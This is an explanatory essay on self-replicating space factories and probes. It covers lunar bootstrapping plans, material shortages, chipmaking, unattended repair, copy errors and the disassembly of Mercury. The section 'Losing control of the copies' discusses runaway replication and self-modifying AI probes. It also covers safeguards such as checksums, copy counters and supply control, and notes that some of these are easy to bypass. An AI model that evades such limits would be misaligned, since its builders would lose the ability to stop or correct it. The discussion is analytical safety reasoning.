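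To avoid sending a complete factory, Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues at NASA's Kennedy Space Center later proposed landing a few modern machines that could not copy themselves but could build cruder ones from lunar soil. They described the plan in *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (2016, first published in a journal in 2012). The first set would weigh 7.7 tonnes and include five excavators, two chemical plants, a metal refinery, a machine for making solar cells, eight 3D printers and three humanoid robots. The next set would have to be 2.5 times as heavy to do the same work, because the first lunar alloys would be poor. Over six generations, lunar industry would advance from roughly eighteenth-century machines to modern ones.

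Electronics would be the last parts made locally. Earth would first send whole machines, then boxes of electronics, then only chips, and finally nothing. In the slower of two main cases, 12 tonnes landed on the Moon lead to 156 tonnes of equipment. In the faster one, 41 tonnes lead to as much as 40,000 tonnes. Both cases use two-year generations, and in the faster one the equipment doubles about once a year.

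These results come from a spreadsheet whose most important entries are assumptions. Metzger and colleagues set targets for the share of electronics made on the Moon: 90% in the third generation, then 95%, 99% and 100%. The spreadsheet calculates what would follow if lunar factories met those targets, but not whether they could. The main cases also assume that each printer produces half a kilogram of parts an hour, whereas commercial printers at the time produced 0.10 to 0.15. At that speed, a generation could take ten years instead of two. The group expected to solve this by printing moulds and casting the parts in them. Growth would also fall more than tenfold if the solar cells worked 40% of the time instead of the 70% possible near the poles.

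The group also left out the cost of developing the machines and of paying people on Earth to operate them remotely. Transformative AI could do both jobs, which would remove some of the expense and perhaps some of the delay. That would be a large change from what Metzger later expected in *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016), which was that establishing such an industry would take several decades. Transport already looks affordable. In the newsletter *Import AI 480* (November 2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, returned to the plan and estimated that landing 12 to 41 tonnes with SpaceX's Starship rocket would cost $1.5 to $4.2 billion at list prices.

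The smallest of the four designs would make only part of each copy from local materials. *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (Borgue and Hein, 2020) describes a 70-kilogram spacecraft that would collect metal powder and carbon compounds from asteroids, mix them into a printable clay and make 47 kilograms of each copy. The other 23 kilograms, including chips, solar cells, wiring and any lasers, would come from a stock that the first probe carried from Earth, and copying would end when that stock ran out.

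Borgue and Hein calculated that the probe would become cheaper to launch than a series of ordinary ones after about 17 copies. The weights they list suggest a later point, beyond 20 copies, because an ordinary probe without mining and copying equipment weighs only 25 kilograms, so each copy would save just 2 kilograms of launched mass. They thought engineers could build the probe within ten years, but did not say how long it would take to copy itself. They kept it small partly because the AI of 2020 could not run a large factory, a limit that transformative AI would remove.

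| Design | Mass sent | Closure | Pace | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA lunar factory | 100 tonnes | 100% in principle, 90–95% probably cheaper | Copies itself in 1 year (assumed) | Made on the Moon |
| Interstellar seed | 443 tonnes | 100% (assumed) | Doubles in 52 years | Made on site |
| Six-generation lunar industry | 12–41 tonnes | Rises to 100% | 2 years per generation (assumed) | Imported until the fifth generation |
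| Small asteroid probe | 70 kg, plus parts for copies | About 70% | Not given | All brought along |

None of the four shows that a factory of the stated size can make all its own parts. Three assume it or set it as a target, and the fourth avoids the problem by bringing the parts that are hardest to make.

### Scarce elements, oils and chips

Seven elements make up about 98% of the soil in the Moon's dark plains: oxygen, silicon, iron, calcium, aluminium, magnesium and titanium. These are useful for making frames, wires, glass and solar cells, but many other things need elements that are very scarce there. The table uses the NASA study's soil measurements and its assumption that chemical plants recover 93% of every element.

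| Element | Amount in a tonne of soil | Soil needed for 1 kg | Example of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron | 132 kg | 8 kg | Frames, tools |
| Carbon | 104 g | 10 tonnes | Plastics, oils, steel |
| Hydrogen | 55 g | 20 tonnes | Plastics, solvents |
| Copper | 14 g | 75 tonnes | Motors, wiring |
| Boron | 4.8 g | 225 tonnes | Adjusting how silicon conducts |
| Molybdenum | 0.5 g | 2,100 tonnes | Dry lubricants |
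| Gold | 0.003 g | 400,000 tonnes | Electrical contacts |

A factory may need only a little of each. The NASA group therefore calculated how much soil a kilogram of finished machinery would require:

R = p / (s × e)

Here p is an element's share of the product, s is its share of the soil, and e is the fraction that the plant recovers. Copper made up about 1.4% of the materials American industry used in the 1970s. A factory with the same composition would need about 1,030 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machinery to supply its copper. A plant can extract several elements from the same soil, so the total depends on the element that requires the most soil.

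The total came to 2,984 kilograms of soil for all 84 elements in the American mix, and 45 kilograms for the 18 elements that the group thought its lunar factory would need. In both cases, the first 90% of the machinery's mass needed no more than 14 kilograms of soil. The group concluded that importing the last 5 to 10% might well be cheaper than digging for it. The totals are probably too low, since a plant is unlikely to recover 93% of a metal present at three parts per billion.

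Ice near the Moon's poles eases some of these shortages. Metzger and colleagues counted on it for carbon, nitrogen and hydrogen, which lunar plants could use to make plastics and rubber for seals, gaskets and insulation. They also warned that the ice is limited, and wanted industry to move to the asteroids as soon as possible. Some asteroids are rich in carbon compounds and water, and others in iron and nickel, so a complete industry might need to visit several and carry materials between them. A probe at another star might have to do the same without a map of where the materials were.

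Lubricants are harder to make from local materials than their small mass suggests. Ordinary oils contain carbon and hydrogen, and many evaporate in a vacuum. Spacecraft often use dry molybdenum disulphide instead, but molybdenum is one of the scarcest useful metals on the Moon.

Microchips contain very little material, mostly silicon, which is plentiful, but the tools for making them are a problem. A chip plant starts with silicon that has only about one foreign atom in a billion. It grows the silicon into a crystal, cuts slices, coats them with a light-sensitive polymer and projects a pattern onto the coating. It then etches the pattern into the surface, adds traces of elements such as boron, and lays down thin layers of metal and insulation. Many of these steps repeat dozens of times, and they need different machines, very pure gases and chemicals, and almost dust-free air. The machines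 contain lenses, lasers, pumps and more chips. The most advanced lithography machines, which project the patterns, weigh about 150 tonnes or more, so a single one would outweigh the NASA group's entire seed.

Chips were the slowest product even in Freitas's design. Freitas estimated from the output of factories around 1980 that a one-tonne robot could make about 30 kilograms of chips a year, compared with 50 tonnes of ordinary parts. The seed would have needed about 700 tonnes of chipmaking robots, more than its total mass, to produce enough computers for the full factory in time. Freitas instead proposed sending far fewer and having half of them spend 267 years making more of their own parts before they turned to electronics.

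That calculation allowed 22 kilograms of computers for every tonne of factory. Modern computers do far more per kilogram, so a factory designed now would need a much smaller mass of chips. But the tools that make those chips are much more complicated than those of 1980, and a fully closed factory would have to make the tools as well.

### Designing around what is missing

One possible answer is for AI to redesign the products. Engineers choose materials that are cheap on Earth, so they have little reason to design a motor without copper or a pump without rubber. AI systems doing the equivalent of centuries of engineering work could look for designs that use materials from lunar soil.

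The old studies support this as far as raw materials go. Cutting the list of elements from 84 to 18 reduced the digging 66-fold. Freitas made almost no attempt to simplify the interstellar probe, and the factory would have had to process about 108,000 tonnes of ore for each tonne of finished probe, not counting fuel. Molybdenum accounts for almost two-thirds of that ore, so replacing it with another heat-resistant material could save more digging than any improvement in the mines. Freitas considered a much harder way to save ore, making the scarce elements from common ones in fusion reactors. This would have taken slightly more power than the whole world uses now, from reactors weighing nearly seven times as much as the factory.

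Simpler electronics are possible too. Metzger and colleagues expected the first lunar chips to have fewer transistors than chips from Earth but to work well enough for lunar machines. *Self replicating probes in SETI*, also from Carleton University, proposes 3D printing neural network circuits from asteroid materials and describes the technology for self-replication as "under development and imminent".

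However, reducing the number of elements doesn't necessarily reduce the number of tools. The NASA group's figure of 45 kilograms counts the atoms in a factory, and having the right atoms is far from having a working chip plant. Each substitution can also create a new gap, because a different material may need a machine that the factory doesn't have. The group proposed checking a design repeatedly, adding machines until every part had a source and then removing any that were unnecessary. AI could do this much faster than people, but the smallest complete factory might still be very large.

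Simpler designs also slow replication. If poor alloys make every machine 2.5 times as heavy and the factory's output stays the same, each copy takes 2.5 times as long. Crude chips are a further disadvantage because today's most capable AI runs on the most advanced chips available. A lunar factory could leave the difficult thinking to computers on Earth, with a delay of about two and a half seconds for each exchange. A factory at another star would have to run its AI on hardware it had brought or made.

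The alternative is to keep sending the small, hard-to-make parts from Earth. In the plan by Metzger and colleagues, electronics make up about 390 kilograms of the first 7.7-tonne set of equipment, or 5%. If Earth supplied all the electronics and the Moon made everything else, each imported tonne would support 20 tonnes of new equipment. Each tonne would support much more if Earth sent only bare chips and the boxes, boards and wiring were made on the Moon.

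Metzger and colleagues rejected imports from Earth as a permanent solution because they would have to grow as fast as the industry. In their model, within a few decades even the chips became too expensive to launch. But they assumed that Earth's economy would stay much as it is. In an industrial explosion, rockets and chip factories on Earth would multiply as well. If the tonnage reaching the Moon doubled as often as lunar industry did, the need for imports would not limit that industry until growth on Earth slowed and industry in space began to outgrow what Earth could supply.

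So the missing few per cent might not delay a first launch much, if that launch needs only a moderate amount of industry in space. They may matter more for the probe, though it could carry enough chips to last until its factory could make them, as Metzger and colleagues planned for the Moon. Those imports, 12 to 41 tonnes, would fit within Armstrong and Sandberg's upper limit for a probe's payload but would be far too heavy for their 30-gram model, which assumes replicators of a kind nobody has built.

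### What exists at the end of 2026

Engineers have tested many of the separate steps, mostly on Earth. Metzger's group and its partners ran small chemical plants for processing lunar soil on Mauna Kea, a volcano in Hawaii, in 2008 and 2010. By then, NASA's field tests had covered only basic oxygen production, not plastics or finished metal parts. On Mars, NASA's MOXIE experiment made 122 grams of oxygen from the atmosphere between 2021 and 2023.

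Borgue and Hein list several steps towards mining asteroids and printing parts in space. The Japanese probe Hayabusa2 and NASA's OSIRIS-REx collected material from asteroids. The company Planetary Resources announced in 2016 that it had printed an object on Earth from meteorite metal. A printer on the International Space Station has made plastic parts since 2016. These projects collected samples or made simple parts, whereas a seed factory would have to turn soil into a finished machine and then use that machine to make another.

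NASA also plans a permanent base on the Moon. Kovac (2026), in *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX plans to build satellite factories on the moon*, reported that the agency aimed to complete it by 2032 and power it with a nuclear reactor. A base would provide two things a factory needs, electricity and experience of working in lunar dust, but the base could import all its equipment from Earth.

The plan in Kovac's headline dates from August 2026, when Elon Musk told SpaceX investors that factories staffed largely by robots would build satellites on the Moon "faster than you think". Patrick Suermann, a construction scientist at Texas A&M University, told Kovac that lunar manufacturing wasn't a ludicrous idea, because launching from the Moon takes less fuel. (Suermann also called fuel the most expensive part of a launch. For present rockets the vehicle costs far more, although low gravity also allows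 a smaller vehicle.)

Musk was describing a future project. The hardware SpaceX could show was Starship, which was still in testing. On its latest flight, it released 20 satellites, and a brief fire broke out after splashdown. Even if SpaceX builds the lunar factories, they may not be self-replicating, because a satellite factory can be profitable while importing all the machines it uses.

Musk also claimed that Starship would one day lift more than a million tons to orbit each year, which could matter more to closure than the factories. Metzger and colleagues assumed that landing one kilogram near the lunar poles requires about four in low Earth orbit, so a million tons in orbit would mean roughly 250,000 tons on the Moon. If all of that were electronics, and electronics were 5% of the equipment's mass, it would support five million tons of new lunar equipment a year. An industry of that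 size could be very useful for building launchers and solar collectors, even if it made no chips.

*Elon Musk reveals SpaceX vision for self-replicating spacecraft 'Von Neumann probe'* (The News International, 2026) reports that the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase asked online in June whether SpaceX should build a self-replicating spacecraft. Musk replied that "a legion of Optimi combined with solar panels" would be the first, referring to Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus. His one-sentence reply included no design. Robots and solar panels could provide labour and power, but Optimus contains motors, batteries and chips. To make these parts for new copies, the robots would also need the mines, refineries, chemical works and chip plants that Metzger and colleagues spread over six generations.

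## Running and repairing factories without people

A list of machines leaves out the operators, fitters and engineers who keep a factory going. On the Moon, machines could do that work with help from Earth, but at another star they would have to do all of it themselves, for decades and perhaps centuries.

### The jobs people do now

Machines have to find ore before they can process it, and the ground may not behave as their designers expected. NASA's InSight lander carried a self-hammering probe to Mars that was designed to dig as deep as five metres. The probe needed loose soil to grip its sides, but the soil clumped. In January 2021, after almost two years of trying fixes sent from Earth, the team gave up with the probe barely below the surface.

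Marinko (2026), in *A Metallurgist’s Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes*, says mining is easier than concentrating the useful elements, which plants on Earth do with water, gravity and air. Magnetic and electrostatic separators don't need these, but they work poorly on fine, clinging dust. Ore also varies from load to load, so somebody has to keep adjusting the heat, the chemicals and the timing.

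Furnaces need heat-resistant linings, which are themselves made in hot furnaces, so a factory that lost its last furnace might be unable to make another. Marinko knows of no study that has worked through this loop in the detail a process engineer would want. Readers replied that some asteroids contain metallic iron and nickel, which magnets could pick out, and that a rotating plant could supply artificial gravity. Both ideas would help at some sites, but neither is a worked-out process.

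Robots then have to assemble the parts, test the result and find the cause of any failure. A pump that seems to deliver too little may have a worn seal, a blocked pipe or a faulty sensor. If the seal is worn and the factory has no rubber, someone has to design a different pump.

### How distance moves control to the site

Suppose an expert on Earth needs 20 exchanges with a machine to diagnose a fault, each time requesting a test and waiting for the result. The table counts only the signals' travel time.

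| Site | One exchange | Twenty exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Moon | 2.5 seconds | 50 seconds |
| Mars | 6 to 44 minutes | 2 to 15 hours |
| Proxima Centauri | 8.5 years | 170 years |

Operators on Earth could steer a lunar robot directly if it moved slowly and could stop itself before a collision. They could set the day's work for a site on Mars, but a furnace there that overheated in five minutes would be ruined before they could respond. They could send new designs and general advice to a site at another star, but the site would have to handle everything else.

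Putting capable AI on the site removes the communication delay with Earth, but the AI still lacks the support it would have on Earth. Wang (2025), in *Space AI*, points out that most applied AI relies on plentiful data, easy maintenance and people who can step in. Machines in space have to cope with radiation, tight energy budgets and, often, conditions that nobody has recorded.

### How much computing a probe needs

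*Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* (Hein and Baxter, 2018) examines what AI an interstellar probe would need. The simplest type of probe, the Explorer, follows a science plan fixed before launch and might make its own spare parts. The Philosopher plans its own research, and the Ambassador handles contact with aliens. The work of a self-sufficient factory falls mainly to the Founder, which has to identify resources, process materials, and design, build, and test products.

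They thought the main challenge for a self-replicating probe's AI would be adapting the probe's design to local resources. A general process such as sintering, which heats powder until the grains stick together, works on many soils but may give weaker parts. Pure metals and alloys make better parts, but each needs its own specialised process. The AI would have to decide where a weaker part was good enough.

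To estimate the mass of the computer, Hein and Baxter assumed that human-level AI would need as much computing as a simulation of a human brain, which they put at 10²⁰ operations a second. They expected hardware in 2050 to manage 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second per kilogram, 100,000 times the figure for an existing supercomputer. That gives

10²⁰ / (2.5 × 10¹⁵) = 40,000 kg

or 40 tonnes. The computer would draw about 100 megawatts, which would take 100 tonnes of solar cells to supply and 100 tonnes of radiators to get rid of as heat. With 20 tonnes for everything else, the probe came to 260 tonnes on arrival.

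Today's AI, which doesn't simulate a brain, needs far less hardware than this. A rack of 72 Nvidia chips of a type sold in 2025 weighs about 1.4 tonnes, draws about 120 kilowatts and can run a very large language model. By Hein and Baxter's figures, solar cells and radiators for the rack would add about a quarter of a tonne. Transformative AI might need many such racks, and the racks aren't protected against years of cosmic rays. Even so, computing no longer looks like a reason for a probe to weigh hundreds of tonnes.

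### What AI and robots can do unattended

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, rates tasks by how long they take a skilled person. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) defines METR's 50% time horizon as the time a person takes to complete software tasks that an AI has a 50% chance of solving. The horizon measures task difficulty rather than how long an agent can run by itself, since an agent may need only an hour for a job that takes a person a day.

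In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours. Ajeya Cotra then guessed that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of more than 40 hours. By early March, Cotra already thought that forecast much too cautious, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace it would reach a working year in about 20 months.

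A factory needs AI that succeeds much more than half the time. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists Claude Opus 4.6's horizon as about 12 hours at a 50% success rate, but only about 70 minutes at 80%. Even at 80%, ten jobs in a row would all succeed only 11% of the time unless something caught the failures. Projecting the trend forward is also risky. Fithian reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

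Some factory work suits AI systems well because a thermometer or gauge quickly shows whether an adjustment worked. They are weaker where success is hard to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The choice of a new alloy for a part that must last 30 years is also hard to check, since the real test takes 30 years.

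All these results come from work on computers. Machines working alone on another world have their best record in driving. On 11 October 2026 the Perseverance rover passed Opportunity's total on Mars, setting the record for distance driven beyond Earth (NASA, 2026). collectSPACE's *Perseverance Mars rover sets record for distance driven on another world* (2026) gives the distance as 45.22 kilometres. Perseverance's AutoNav system, which examines the ground ahead and picks a path as the rover moves, did more than 90% of the driving, while an earlier version did about 5% of Opportunity's. Perseverance has covered up to 412 metres in a day, but its average over 2,006 Martian days is about 23 metres because it spends most of its time doing other things.

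People still decide where the rover should go. In December 2025 engineers used Claude to plot a 400-metre route, which roughly halved the planning time, but they checked the route in a simulation before sending it to Mars.

A rover succeeds largely by avoiding obstacles, but a repair robot has to handle objects. It must thread cables, seat seals and free stuck bolts, often while its own hand blocks the camera's view, so it needs to sense force and slip well. Factory robots on Earth mostly avoid this difficulty because fixtures hold each part in a known place. The positions of parts in a broken machine are less predictable. The humanoid robots on sale in 2025 could do little useful work.

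The Japanese company FANUC has run plants since 2001 in which robots build other robots for up to 30 days without supervision. People still maintain those plants and supply them with parts made elsewhere. Designers could make repairs easier by building machines from large modules that a clumsy robot could unplug and replace. Hein and Baxter suggested something similar for the probe's computer, with robots installing spare parts from a store. Modules add mass, however, and the factory has to make whole replacements or repair the removed modules elsewhere.

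### Spares, repair and the repair robots

Suppose a factory has N critical units and stops if any of them fails. If each fails independently with probability p before anything can replace it, the chance that all survive is

(1 − p)^N

With 1,000 units that each have a 1% chance of failure, the factory survives about one time in 23,000. For a 90% chance of survival without spares, each unit's chance of failure would have to fall to about one in 10,000.

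Giving every unit a twin that can take over raises the factory's chance of survival to 90%, because both fail only one time in 10,000, but it doubles the number of units. If all 1,000 units are interchangeable, 20 shared spares raise the chance to 99.8%. A factory built from a few standard parts is therefore much easier to keep running than one full of special equipment.

Over long periods, spares run out and repair matters more. Let each unit fail at a rate λ, let every unit have a running twin, and let robots replace a broken unit in a time τ. The chance per year that a pair fails is about

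2λ²τ

because either unit can fail first and the other must then fail before the replacement arrives. If units fail once a century on average and replacement takes a week, 1,000 pairs have an 82% chance of lasting 50 years. Replacement within a day raises this to 97%. With no replacement, the chance is practically zero. Over those 50 years the robots would fit about 1,000 new units, which the factory must either make or have brought with it.

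The robots also break down. If each fails once a year and another robot needs a week to repair it, a pair has only about a 16% chance of getting through 50 years without both being broken at once. A team of four has a better than 99% chance of always having at least one working robot over the same period, if any of them can repair any other.

All these figures assume that failures are independent, which is their least realistic assumption. Abrasive dust wears every bearing, and a software fault can stop every robot on the same day. If a shared cause had a 1% chance each year of stopping the whole factory for good, the 82% would fall to 50%, and more spares of the same design wouldn't help. Using different designs for the same job would help, but it would require more kinds of parts.

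Marinko also worries that a probe would age on the way to another star, since engineers have records of spacecraft working for only about 50 years. This is a serious problem for the voyages Marinko has in mind, which last tens of thousands of years. A probe travelling at 12% of light speed would reach Proxima Centauri in 35 years, which is within that record. But Voyager has lasted partly because its controllers switched off instruments, and a factory has to stay on while it works.

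### Errors that build up from copy to copy

A slightly worn cutter makes a slightly inaccurate gear, which may end up in the next cutter. Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, argues that such errors could end replication even if the software never changed by a single bit. In Kowald's model a probe of generation n works at a level

S(n) = qⁿ

where q is the share of function that survives each copying. Copying slows as S falls and stops when S reaches 10%. With a 5% loss each time, that happens after 45 generations. If the stars are 5 light years apart, the probes never spread beyond 225 light years.

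Kowald's model assumes the decline it illustrates, because any q below 1 eventually brings copying to an end. Kowald accepts that accurate enough machines would avoid this decline, as living cells do, but argues that builders with limited lifespans wouldn't pay for probes able to copy themselves forever. There is good reason to think they could afford the accuracy, since machinists have long made tools more accurate than the ones they started with. For example, grinding three metal plates against one another in pairs makes all three flat. A factory can also check its gauges against the wavelength of light, which is the same at every star. Barlow thought exploring the galaxy would take roughly 1,000 generations. For probes to last that long, the loss per copy in Kowald's model would have to stay below about 0.23%. Such losses wouldn't delay a first launch, but they could limit how much territory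 the probes eventually reached.

### Losing control of the copies

Carl Sagan and William Newman thought probes that copied themselves too well were the greater danger. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (Wiley, 2011) summarises their 1983 objection that a cautious civilisation would never build such machines, because mutated descendants might destroy their makers or turn the whole galaxy into probes. They offered this as a reason nobody has seen any. Centauri Dreams notes that their argument assumed much faster copying than Tipler's did.

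As a safeguard, Tipler had already suggested designing the probes so that any altered copy would fail to work. Wiley thinks a simple checksum, a short number calculated from the whole set of instructions, might be enough. A new machine would recalculate the checksum before starting up and would not run if the result had changed. With a good 256-bit checksum, a random error would go undetected about once in 10⁷⁷ cases.

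Wiley also compares probe replication with cell division. Filling the galaxy would take about 10¹¹ replications, whereas a human body goes through about 10¹⁶ cell divisions in a lifetime, and many people never get cancer. Wiley therefore puts the risk for the whole galaxy at about a hundred-thousandth of one person's risk of cancer, before counting any benefit from good engineering. This estimate holds only if a probe copying itself is no more likely to go wrong than a cell dividing, and nobody has evidence for that.

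Checksums also can't catch a flaw in the original design, which every copy would inherit. And a factory that must redesign its pumps when it has no rubber can't reject every change. Its builders could lock the goals and copying limits and leave the machine designs open, but something would have to check that each new design still complied with the locked goals and limits. Hein and Baxter called it an open question how to prevent harmful actions by an AI that can modify itself, including its goals. Wiley expects probes at least as intelligent as people to recognise a harmful descendant. But the descendant could be light years away by then, and the parent might have the same fault.

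A limit on the number of copies would contain the damage. Ellery (2022), in *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, proposes a physical counter modelled on telomeres, the caps on chromosomes that shorten as cells divide. Each machine's memory would end in a row of blank cells, and building a copy would remove one from both parent and offspring. If every machine makes r copies per generation, the population after i generations is

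(1 + r)^i

If each machine makes two copies, 13 generations give about 1.6 million machines and 24 give 282 billion, roughly one for every star in the galaxy. (Ellery prints 424 billion, which doesn't fit the formula.) Making two copies per generation requires an additional counter, and Ellery warns that if the counter failed, the machines could multiply without limit, like cancer cells.

Ellery would store the instructions in magnetic memory of the kind used in the Apollo computers, because it resists radiation. At the density Ellery gives, the 272 billion bits that Freitas and Zachary estimated for a lunar factory would fill more than 100,000 cubic metres. A real probe would need denser memory, with the counter as a separate lock, which is easier to bypass.

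Other safeguards work only near home. Ellery and Eiben's *To evolve or not to evolve* (2019) suggests controlling the supply of scarce metals to lunar replicators, so that their owners could stop them by withholding the metals. The plan would also prevent the machines' neural networks from learning, which would make it harder for them to cope with the unexpected. Ellery accepts that a central supply can't restrain an interstellar probe. Barlow would have the nearest colonies ask Earth every 100 years whether to continue, and stop building probes after 1,000 years without a yes. Barlow would also allow updates from home, but these could carry computer viruses.

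Sagan and Newman's argument holds only if every builder is cautious. One reader of Centauri Dreams objected that states built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons even though those were suicidal too. A government that expected a rival to launch might likewise accept a risk of runaway probes that it would otherwise refuse.

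## Taking apart a planet to collect the Sun's energy

Factories that could copy and repair themselves could also build solar collectors, which could power more factories. Armstrong and Sandberg modeled this loop at close to the largest scale possible in the Solar System, with half of Mercury turned into a Dyson swarm. Their figure of 31 years is a common starting point for estimates of how fast anyone could capture the Sun's output, and it follows from a handful of assumptions.

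### Why Mercury, and how the loop works

Mercury is close to the Sun, so each square metre there receives about 9,000 watts of sunlight, six to seven times as much as near Earth. Lifting a kilogram out of Mercury's gravity takes about nine megajoules, compared with 63 for Earth, and there is almost no atmosphere to slow a launch. The planet is roughly 70% metal, mostly iron, and 30% silicate rock. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that half its mass could become reflecting surfaces. Spread over a sphere as wide as Mercury's orbit, that half comes to 3.92 kilograms per square metre, equivalent to a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick. They imagine large, light mirrors that focus sunlight onto heat engines or solar cells, which beam the power where it is needed.

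The work starts with solar panels on the ground. These power mines and mass drivers, which are electromagnetic tracks that throw material into space. Factories turn the material into collectors, and the collectors beam power back to Mercury for more mining. Five assumptions set the pace:

1. The first panels cover one square kilometre.
2. A third of the sunlight that falls on a collector reaches Mercury as usable power.
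3. A tenth of this power lifts material, and refining and losses take the rest.
4. Half of the material becomes collectors.
5. Five years pass between mining the material and switching on the collector.

Armstrong and Sandberg print graphs but no equations. Their assumptions are enough to reconstruct the calculation, though. If A is the area of working collectors and t is the time in years, then

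dA/dt = k × A(t − 5)

where

k = (S × 1/3 × 1/10 × 1/2) / (E × m)

Here S is the sunlight per square metre, E is the nine megajoules needed to lift a kilogram, and m is the 3.92 kilograms in each square metre of collector. With these values k is about 135 per year, so one square metre of collector supplies enough energy to mine and process 135 more every year. The reconstructed run goes like this:

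| Year | Working collectors (km²) | Usable power (watts) | Share of Mercury mined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 × 10⁹ | None |
| 10 | 670 | 2 × 10¹² | Almost none |
| 20 | 5 × 10⁷ | 1.6 × 10¹⁷ | 0.00002% |
| 25 | 9 × 10⁹ | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 0.003% |
| 30 | 1.3 × 10¹² | 4 × 10²¹ | 0.4% |
| 35 | 1.7 × 10¹⁴ | 5 × 10²³ | 50% |
| 35.7 | 3.4 × 10¹⁴ | 1 × 10²⁴ | 100% |
| 40.7 | 4.2 × 10¹⁶ | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 100% |

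In Armstrong and Sandberg's calculation, mining Mercury takes 31 years and 85 days, and most of the material leaves in the last four years. The reconstruction takes nearly 36 years, and 98% of the material leaves in the last four. It assumes that removing each kilogram takes the full nine megajoules, although Mercury's gravity would weaken as the planet shrank. Correcting for this shortens the reconstruction's timeline by about six months. Armstrong and Sandberg's paper doesn't give enough detail to explain the rest of the difference.

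In the reconstruction, under 1% of the collectors are working when the last of Mercury's material is removed. Nearly all the others are still in the five-year production process, so the swarm isn't complete until five years after the planet is gone.

Although each collector takes five years to build, the total area doubles about every eight and a half months. In under three days, a collector gathers as much energy as went into making it. It then spends years powering the mining of material for more collectors, so the stock grows about 140-fold in each five-year period. Shortening the build time has the largest effect. With a build time of one year, mining would finish in ten years, and with one month it would finish in under two. Starting with 1,000 square kilometres of panels instead of one would shorten the mining by only seven years. If every kilogram took ten times as much energy, mining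 would last 59 years, which is much longer but far less than ten times as long.

### What the calculation leaves out

Starting with one square kilometre of panels would require an enormous industry. The panels could power the launch of 33 kilograms every second, or 2,900 tonnes a day. To keep up, factories would have to produce more than 500,000 tonnes of collectors a year. By comparison, NASA's 1980 design for a lunar seed factory would have made 100 tonnes of machinery in its first year of replication. Armstrong and Sandberg allow no time to build the first mines, launchers and factories on Mercury, and they assume this equipment then multiplies as fast as the power supply.

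If the factories multiplied more slowly, their doubling time would determine how long the project took, and the energy figures would hardly matter. A 100-tonne seed needs about 61 doublings to grow to the mass of Mercury. That takes 61 years at one doubling a year and five years at one a month, so the time needed to build the swarm varies in proportion to the doubling time, across the same range as for industry on Earth.

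The model has no separate entry for refining, but the nine-tenths of the power not used for lifting material comes to 81 megajoules for each kilogram mined. Smelters on Earth use about 50 megajoules of electricity to make a kilogram of aluminium, so the energy allowance is reasonable for simple metal mirrors, though it may be too small for solar cells. The allowance doesn't cover the number of refineries needed or the supply of scarce materials. Armstrong and Sandberg accept that Mercury might lack some element that the project needs in bulk, which would then have to be mined elsewhere.

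The last few months are the hardest to believe. When half of Mercury is left, nearly 120 kilograms of rock and metal would have to leave each square metre of its surface every second. The ground would drop by almost two kilometres a day, with all the mines, receivers and mass drivers standing on it. Armstrong and Sandberg say the details are not very important, because exponential growth finishes the job in a small number of cycles. That is true of the early stages, when the machinery can spread over untouched ground, but near the end none is left, and growth depends on moving ever more material and power through a shrinking surface.

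### The heat limit

People raised the problem of heat long before 2013. Robert Bradbury, whose unpublished analysis inspired this part of the plan, told an online discussion group in July 1999 that machines could take Mercury apart in about 11 days. He assumed collectors of one kilogram per square metre and tiny machines that copied themselves very quickly. Leitl (1999), in *SPACE*, replied that Mercury was already hot for machinery and that a little more heating would make it too hot. Bradbury (1999), in *SPACE*, conceded that the power arriving at the planet might eventually exceed any possible cooling. Armstrong and Sandberg mention that cooling the planet's core is a concern but don't calculate how much heat taking the planet apart would release.

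The calculation is short. Pulling Mercury apart against its own gravity takes about 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules. The Sun gives off that much in about 80 minutes, so there is plenty of energy. But some of it would turn into heat on Mercury, and a planet in space can lose heat only by radiating it. The most that a surface can radiate is

P = 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × area × T⁴

where P is in watts, the area is in square metres and T is the temperature in kelvin. At 1,000 K, or about 730 °C, the whole surface of Mercury radiates 4.2 × 10¹⁸ watts. If a tenth of the energy for pulling the planet apart became heat there, getting rid of it would take

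1.8 × 10²⁹ / 4.2 × 10¹⁸ = 4.3 × 10¹⁰ seconds

or more than 1,300 years. A hotter surface would shed the heat much faster, but not much equipment would survive on it. The last column of the table assumes launchers that waste as much energy as they put into the material.

| Surface temperature | Effect | Time if a tenth becomes heat | Time if an equal amount becomes heat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 K | Rock stays mostly solid | 1,300 years | 13,000 years |
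| 2,000 K | Iron and most rock melt | 84 years | 840 years |
| 3,000 K | Iron and rock boil | 17 years | 170 years |
| 4,000 K | The most heat-resistant solids melt | 5 years | 53 years |

In *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, the blogger thequantummilkman assumed equal amounts and concluded that disassembly would take decades to millennia longer than planned. Armstrong and Sandberg's division of the power could slow disassembly even more, because nine-tenths of it goes to refining and losses. If all of that became heat on Mercury, radiating it away at 1,000 K would take about 120,000 years. However, they suggest refining the material in orbit, where the factories would have far more room to radiate heat.

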